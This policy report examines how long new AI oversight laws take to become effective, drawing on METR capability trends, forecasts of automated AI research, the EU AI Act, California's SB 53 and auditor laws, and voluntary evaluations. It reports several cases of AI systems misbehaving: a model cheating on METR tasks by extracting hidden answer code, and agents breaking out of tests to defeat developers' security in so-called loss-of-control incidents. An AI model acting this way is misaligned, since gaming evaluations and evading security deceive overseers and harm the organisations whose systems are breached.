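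Published measurements roughly match the faster rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Going from 40 minutes to 40 hours in 21 months also works out to one doubling every 3.6 months. The close match is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

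The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR can only measure a model's limit if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

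In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 64-fold figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and does not mean that danger or a regulator's workload has increased 64-fold.

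At the four-month doubling rate, a report filed every three months is three-quarters of a doubling out of date by the time the next one is due. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If it sent California its internal-use summaries on the default three-month schedule, the summary due around 1 October could have covered the first two models, but the newest may not have been covered until January.

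Annual documents have a bigger problem, since three doublings in a year make an eightfold increase. California's review of SB 53's definitions and the Cal OES digest are both annual. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe the same problem with their own International AI Safety Report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the months after the report's first edition, the best systems' scores on a very hard expert exam rose from about 5% to about 25%, and the team published an update without waiting for the next edition.

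### The argument that new laws will come too late

The argument has three premises: AI that can automate most AI research may arrive within N years, a new mandate takes M years to produce working oversight, and oversight has to work before that AI arrives. If all three are true and M is larger than N, a mandate begun today may come too late.

Forecasters' recent record gives some support to the first premise. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If OpenAI's target for its AI researcher slips in the same proportion, the 15 months left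 as of December 2026 would become 15 to 45, and the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

The forecasts for 2027 have weaker support because they depend heavily on one METR report about one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with AI responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

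In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Three months earlier, the acceleration that METR's report implied had a probability below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. An error that large is a reason both to revise the forecast and to distrust the model that produces the new one.

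In a simple version of the group's August model, a disagreement about how much AI speeds up programmers today can move the date for an automated coder by a year. This version subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the same calculation gives May 2029, although METR believed that study's results were too low.

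Sceptics object that the benchmarks have little to do with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to estimate that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if task length doubles every four months, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that reliability cannot be inferred from a 50% success rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require working with others.

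These are good reasons to expect N to be larger than the AI Futures Project thinks. But the first premise is only that such AI *may* arrive soon, and even Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029. Companies could also increase N by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

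Waiting for the forecasts to settle is risky, because they can change faster than a government can act. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027. A legislature that had planned around the first date would have lost about two years in roughly eight months, as much time as the EU took to get from the AI Act's entry into force to its enforcement.

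Legislators chose most of the EU's delay, so M is not fixed, contrary to the second premise. The AI Office first used its powers only 22 days after getting them, and SB 53 shows that a legislature can make duties begin within about three months. Hiring is harder to speed up because new posts have to wait for a budget, as California's did. Soares reports that the 38 extra staff for the AI Office also depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

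M is also much smaller for a law that already exists. The EU and California have already spent most of the time needed to write a law and open a reporting channel, so most of the remaining delay is in hiring and learning to use the reports. An amendment can build on that work, as the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes did, although a ban is easier to introduce than a new kind of technical inspection.

The third premise is true of only some kinds of oversight. Incomplete oversight was already useful in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before its enforcement powers began, and the Midas Project used public documents to challenge OpenAI five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The incidents involved AI that was far from able to replace its developers' research staff, so there was something to oversee regardless of the value of N.

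Checking a company's claims and stopping a dangerous project both require preparation. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, explains that Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it said it had not reached this point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading METR's November report, thought Anthropic appeared to have reached it. An authority that started hiring engineers only then could not have checked in time whether the promised protections were in place.

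Faster research would also make any remaining delay more harmful. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, they improve as much during a three-month wait for a report as they used to in six months. Rodriguez adds that each new generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to verify that it is safe.

So the conclusion is too strong for reporting in general. A law that starts late can still give officials useful information, but if the AI arrives first, the law is unlikely to let them verify that information or intervene.

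### Arrival in 2028, 2032 or 2050

How much the delays matter depends on the date. If legislators proposed a new mandate in January 2027 and it moved at the AI Act's pace, the first formal requests for information would go out around May 2032, about 64 months later. A Californian bill proposed that month and signed in late September would normally take effect in January 2028, with money for staff that July and the staff in place around October. The Omnibus took a little over a year from proposal to the start of its new ban, and a mandate that moved as fast would start in early 2028.

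| Mandate proposed in January 2027 | When it is ready | AI arrives in March 2028 | AI arrives in October 2032 | AI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law at the AI Act's pace | May 2032 | Four years late | Five months early | Over 17 years early |
| New law at SB 53's pace | Duties in January 2028, new staff in October 2028 | Duties in time, staff seven months late | Four years early | 21 years early |
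| Amendment at the Omnibus's pace | January 2028 | Less than two months early | Over four years early | About 22 years early |

If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028, even a quick Californian law would produce little before then. Developers would have published their frameworks and would have to report incidents, but the first quarterly summary of internal use would not be due until around the start of April. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, none of the mandates in the table would apply yet. Governments would have to rely on the laws they already have, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

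If AGI arrives in October 2032, a law that moves at the AI Act's pace would produce working oversight only five months earlier, in May, and a single missed deadline could use up that margin. Metaculus' early-2026 forecast, which is fairly moderate, implies a roughly 40% chance that AGI arrives before May 2032 and such a law is too late. This assumes that the probability rises steadily between 2029 and 2033. A law that moves at California's pace would leave four years to find and correct mistakes.

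If the AI arrives in 2050, the delays measured here would hardly affect whether oversight is ready for it. Legislators could wait several years for better evidence and still have time. Their main difficulty would be keeping the law current, since a threshold such as SB 53's 10^26 operations is unlikely to keep identifying the most capable models for two decades. While they waited, though, nobody would have to report the less dramatic incidents.

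### Acting early or waiting

Those who want to legislate at once argue that acting too late is a worse mistake than acting too early. If AI develops slowly, an early reporting law means some paperwork for companies, but if it develops quickly, a government that waited can't recover the lost time. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety bill, told Mission Local that the problem is like national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". In Europe, Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident before acting.

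The forecasters with the shortest timelines do not think reporting is enough. Lifland and colleagues called in November for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If they are right, a reporting law could alert officials to the problem too late for them to solve it.

Others fear that early laws will lock in bad rules. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged caution about SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The incidents of 2026 have weakened that objection, but SB 53 supports the fear of lock-in. Cal OES reads a definition in the law, written in 2025, as excluding the most prominent incident of summer 2026, and New York and Illinois had adopted the same definition by then.

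However, legislators discovered the flaw because the law was in force when the incident happened. Arnold and Llerena think agencies should have narrow powers to revise what companies must report, partly because some events will become less important to report once people understand them. They also argue that a light duty can safely cover more kinds of events than an expensive one. This seems right, because a badly drafted form wastes some time, while a badly drafted licence could keep a useful product off the market. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for licences than for reports.

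METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence for voluntary arrangements. METR began on 12 August and published 85 days later, on 5 November. SB 53 took longer than that just to start binding developers. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, and no government is publicly known to have had as much access. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

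But Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and other companies don't have to do the same. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also concedes that policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress from outside. His reasons count against publishing the evidence, but much less against giving it to a government in confidence. Naam doubts the short forecasts, but he also criticizes the redactions and wants every AI company to publish more data, so people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive can still agree on disclosure.

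Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna prefers federal regulation by a new AI safety institute. He has a point about expertise, and Arnold and Llerena also expect the federal government to lead on serious national security risks because states often lack the resources and authority. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents would have taken 54 months even if the agency had finished it last September. If Congress passed a comprehensive AI law in January 2027 and the rule under it also took 54 months, companies would start reporting in July 2031. A preference for federal rules is a weak reason to leave the gaps in state laws open until then, though it is a good reason to begin work in Congress.

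## Ways to shorten the delay

A government can shorten the delay by removing a step, starting it earlier or running it alongside another. Governments have tried most of the possible remedies, for AI or in other fields, and each has a drawback.

### Duties that bind without a rule

Writing an agency's rule can be the slowest step. CISA's rule would have taken about 54 months at best, compared with three months for SB 53, which put its definitions in the statute. But a mistake in a statutory definition stays until the legislature corrects it.

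A legislature can shorten the delay by putting a simple reporting duty in the law and letting an agency add to it. The law might require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, and authorise the agency to add other events later. Companies would still have to report these break-ins if the agency's rule was late.

OpenAI has asked for roughly this kind of duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" means the duty would cover some near misses, but it would not cover an escape that threatened only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made the request on 21 August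 2026, in the last days of the legislative session, and legislators did not change the definition.

California could also skip the wait for 1 January. Its constitution lets a bill take effect on signature if two-thirds of each house pass it as an urgency measure. For SB 53 this would have saved 94 days but left Cal OES no time to prepare. An urgency measure makes more sense for a small amendment to a law that is already working.

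### An existing agency, with money for the work

California avoided creating a new body by giving the reports to Cal OES, much as China did by building on its algorithm registry. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed measure that would instead establish an independent California AI Safety Commission. A new commission could recruit specialists and would have no other duties, but it would need commissioners, offices and procedures before it could review reports.

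Giving the work to an existing agency can shorten the delay because the agency already has staff, although their expertise may be in another field. In August, the Governor of California (2026) listed an expanded role for the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center among recent steps on AI and security.

The agency also needs money for the new work. If SB 53 had included an appropriation, Cal OES could have started recruiting on 1 January 2026 instead of waiting for the budget year that began on 1 July. If recruiting took three months, the new staff would have started in April, before the Hugging Face attack, instead of in October. However, legislators have to commit the money before they know how many reports will arrive, and a bill that includes spending is harder to pass.

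Fees on companies are another source of money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that help pay for the staff who review their products. Fees reduce an agency's wait for general funds, but they also make it depend on the industry it supervises.

### Borrowed experts

Temporary advisers can start quickly if their task is narrow. Newsom named four outside experts on 23 September 2026, five days after ordering a review of California's AI laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The EU took 15 months to appoint its scientific panel, but it needed 60 people for a standing role rather than four for two months. California's experts were also mostly scholars and former officials who could advise on policy, and none had the job of examining a model.

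Cal OES has made at least one relevant hire. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, says that Michael Chen, who helped write it, has since moved from the University of Oxford to the agency. It is unclear whether he holds one of the two posts in the governor's budget proposal.

Two other contributors to the Carnegie report went to Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Governments and companies are hiring from the same small group, so an agency that borrows experts needs rules on which companies' files they may see. California already bars private auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An agency could apply the same rule to its temporary staff, though this would shrink the pool of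 candidates, as the EU's rules did for its panel.

### Channels and powers ready on the first day

The AI Office did not have to build a portal because the Commission already had EU SEND. Any legislature can require an agency to open its intake channel before the reporting duties begin. The main risk is that officials will design the form before they know what they need to ask. If the channel is late, companies can send a short notice through an ordinary channel and hold back the dangerous details until there is a secure one.

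A law can require developers to preserve data before the government has a channel for receiving reports. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. If companies had to keep the logs of an incident from the day the law took effect, officials who arrived nine months later could still ask for them. The drawbacks are the cost of storage and the risk of exposing users' private information in the logs.

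Enforcement powers can also start on the same day as the reporting duty. If the AI Office had been able to demand documents from 2 August 2025, it could have sent its first formal requests up to a year earlier. California's Attorney General, who did not have to wait for enforcement powers, sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is unclear how far the suit relies on SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

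A power to sue is of limited use to an authority that can't see what companies are doing. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Giving Cal OES the power to question developers would therefore help more than larger fines.

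### California's attempt to speed up

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence and reports. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

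But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers an incentive instead. Mondaq explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Companies with good lawyers may find that worth paying for, but those with something to hide can skip the audit.

The original timetable was slow. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the deadline for the registry as 1 January 2029, 845 days after Newsom signed the laws. On 18 September, nine days after signing, he issued an order to bring some of the deadlines forward. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security, and apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons.

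The order requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December seems right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the same date. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* also quotes Newsom as saying he was moving up the oversight of auditors "by a full year", which fits December. With that date, the registry's lead time would fall from 845 days to 448.

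The executive order can speed up the agency's work, but it can't make private companies comply sooner. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029. The order also can't appropriate money, so the agency may have to do the work with its current staff. An early registry could still be useful. If legislators made audits compulsory from January 2028, developers could choose auditors from an existing list, which might have been a year away on the original timetable.

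The order also called for advice on changing the law, due by 16 November. Random Lengths News lists four subjects for that advice: placing verification organisations inside AI laboratories, having them check the documents that SB 53 requires, creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

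The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of its deadline, 59 days after the order. The Governor of California published it two days later with a summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists more of the recommendations than the summary does. Some could start much sooner than others, and the second column of the table gives inferred reasons.

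| Recommendation | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Only an amendment; the portal is open |
| Report a wider range of incidents | A new definition in the law |
| Protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees | Only an amendment |
| Disclose the computing resources used to automate AI development | An agreed way to count them |
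| Show that the developer can shut its model down | A test, and someone to judge the result |
| Follow state standards for safety, security and transparency | The standards |
| Undergo testing by licensed auditors throughout development | Licensing rules and enough qualified auditors |
| Obey emergency shutdown orders | Officials who can judge the evidence within hours |
| Respect limits on AI that designs its successors | A way to measure this and a limit to apply |

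Legislators could pass the top three in a short bill. If they put everything into one bill with one start date, the 48-hour deadline might not take effect until the auditors are licensed. Separate start dates would avoid this.

None of the recommendations had become law by the start of December. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Newsom had raised the idea of a special legislative session in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

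Newsom's latest plan goes further than any of the remedies above. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that he intended to sign an order letting agencies start work on new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them. There was no confirmation by then that he had signed it. If a bill introduced in December becomes law the following September, agencies could gain about nine months to design forms and write job descriptions. Some of that work would be wasted if the bill changed or failed, and agencies would still need the legislature's approval for new money.

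### Speed against permanence

The fastest American requirement for AI reports came from an executive order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. He needed no new statute because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used those powers to require developers to report, including on their safety tests. That September the department proposed a rule to require regular reports, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

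President Biden put a reporting requirement in place by executive order about as quickly as California did through SB 53, but his lasted less than 15 months. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute requires a legislative vote. An executive order is still worth using if officials treat it as temporary and start work on a permanent law immediately.

Newsom's order is less fragile because it speeds up laws that already exist. Both of its 2027 deadlines fall after he leaves office in January. If Becerra revoked the order, the registry would be delayed by about a year, but AB 1405 would still require one by 2029.

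### Voluntary substitutes

Companies can agree to oversight faster than a legislature can impose it, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's early notices to the Commission showed. Both companies also said in September that they would accept outside monitors, and about two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators.

ITPro describes what each of the four evaluators will do. Apollo Research will examine selected models, including unreleased ones, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the evaluators may talk to engineers and see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved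 versions of a model, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no such access.

OpenAI chose what the agreements cover. METR's focus on one large training run may miss another attack like the Hugging Face one, which began in a test of hacking skill. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's account mentions no requirement for evaluators to tell a government about a problem.

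Auditors are also "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which can decide not to work with them again, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing. The November recommendations would address this by having state officials assign auditors to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Those two changes would make voluntary audits more like inspections, but they require a law.

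The leading companies are also discussing an industry body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The Authority can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to join and it has the backing of a federal agency. Without those two features, an AI version would have little power over a company that chose not to join.

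Britain has tried the voluntary approach longest, testing models since 2023 through an institute that needs the developers' consent. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's protection, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Both gaps remained after three years, even though the institute had good staff and good relations with the laboratories.

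ARI (2026) and other groups made a similar complaint to the US Senate in September, writing that the companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is true and a reason to add a law, but the access is still worth accepting in the meantime. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory this winter will learn which documents matter, which can help legislators decide what to require.

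### The risks of hurrying

Ziosi and colleagues warn that waiting leaves society exposed, but that responding too early may entrench ineffective policies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the two auditing laws for a similar reason, saying California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

California's agency can reduce this problem when it writes its criteria. SB 813 requires it to minimise duplicate work by accepting audits that companies have already prepared for substantially similar requirements. If a national standard appears in 2028, a company that meets it may not have to start again. Legislators can also give a hurried definition an expiry date, so that they have to review it.

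Hurried enforcement can make companies say less, because a frank report may become evidence against them. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. Officials would learn more but give up some penalties, and a company might report a problem mainly to gain protection. A pilot with a fixed end date seems a sensible way to find out how often that happens.

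Legal challenges are harder to plan for. The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from acting alone on AI. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted in August that less than a year before, some AI companies that now want regulation had been trying to get most states' laws on AI overturned. If a court suspends a badly drafted law, the state can lose more time than it saved.

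The shutdown power is probably the California proposal most exposed to lawsuits. An order would take effect before a judge had reviewed it and could cost a company a lot of money. The recommendations therefore require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and limit officials to the least restrictive measure that would work. The developer could also ask a court to suspend the order. Drafting these protections carefully takes time, so it would be safer to put the shutdown power and the 48-hour deadline in separate bills. A lawsuit against one would then be less likely to delay the other.

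### Which remedies save the most time

Removing a step shortens the total delay only if other steps were waiting for it. The ranking below is this report's inference from the delays in the EU, California and the American cyber rule, not a published finding.

| Rank | Remedy | Step it removes | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duties that bind without a rule | The wait for a final rule | About 51 months, if CISA's rule had moved as fast as SB 53 |
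| 2 | Power to demand documents from the first day | The gap between duty and enforcement | Up to 12 months in the EU |
| 3 | Money and posts in the law | The wait for the next budget | Six months in California |
| 4 | An existing agency | Setting up a new body | Months or more, but hard to measure |
| 5 | Temporary experts | Part of recruitment | Probably a few months |
| 6 | A channel built before the duties | The wait for a portal | 28 to 130 days in California |

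Using an existing agency ranks only fourth because the EU set up its AI Office more than a year before the duties for AI models began, so companies were not waiting for it. Opening a reporting channel early ranks last because developers could send reports by other means while Cal OES prepared its portal. Preparing before a law passes could rank near the top, but nobody has yet shown that it works for AI.

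The order also depends on what a government already has. A new federal law in the United States would benefit most from duties that take effect without waiting for a rule. California already has such duties, an agency and a portal, so it would gain more from letting Cal OES question developers and paying for staff who know what to ask.
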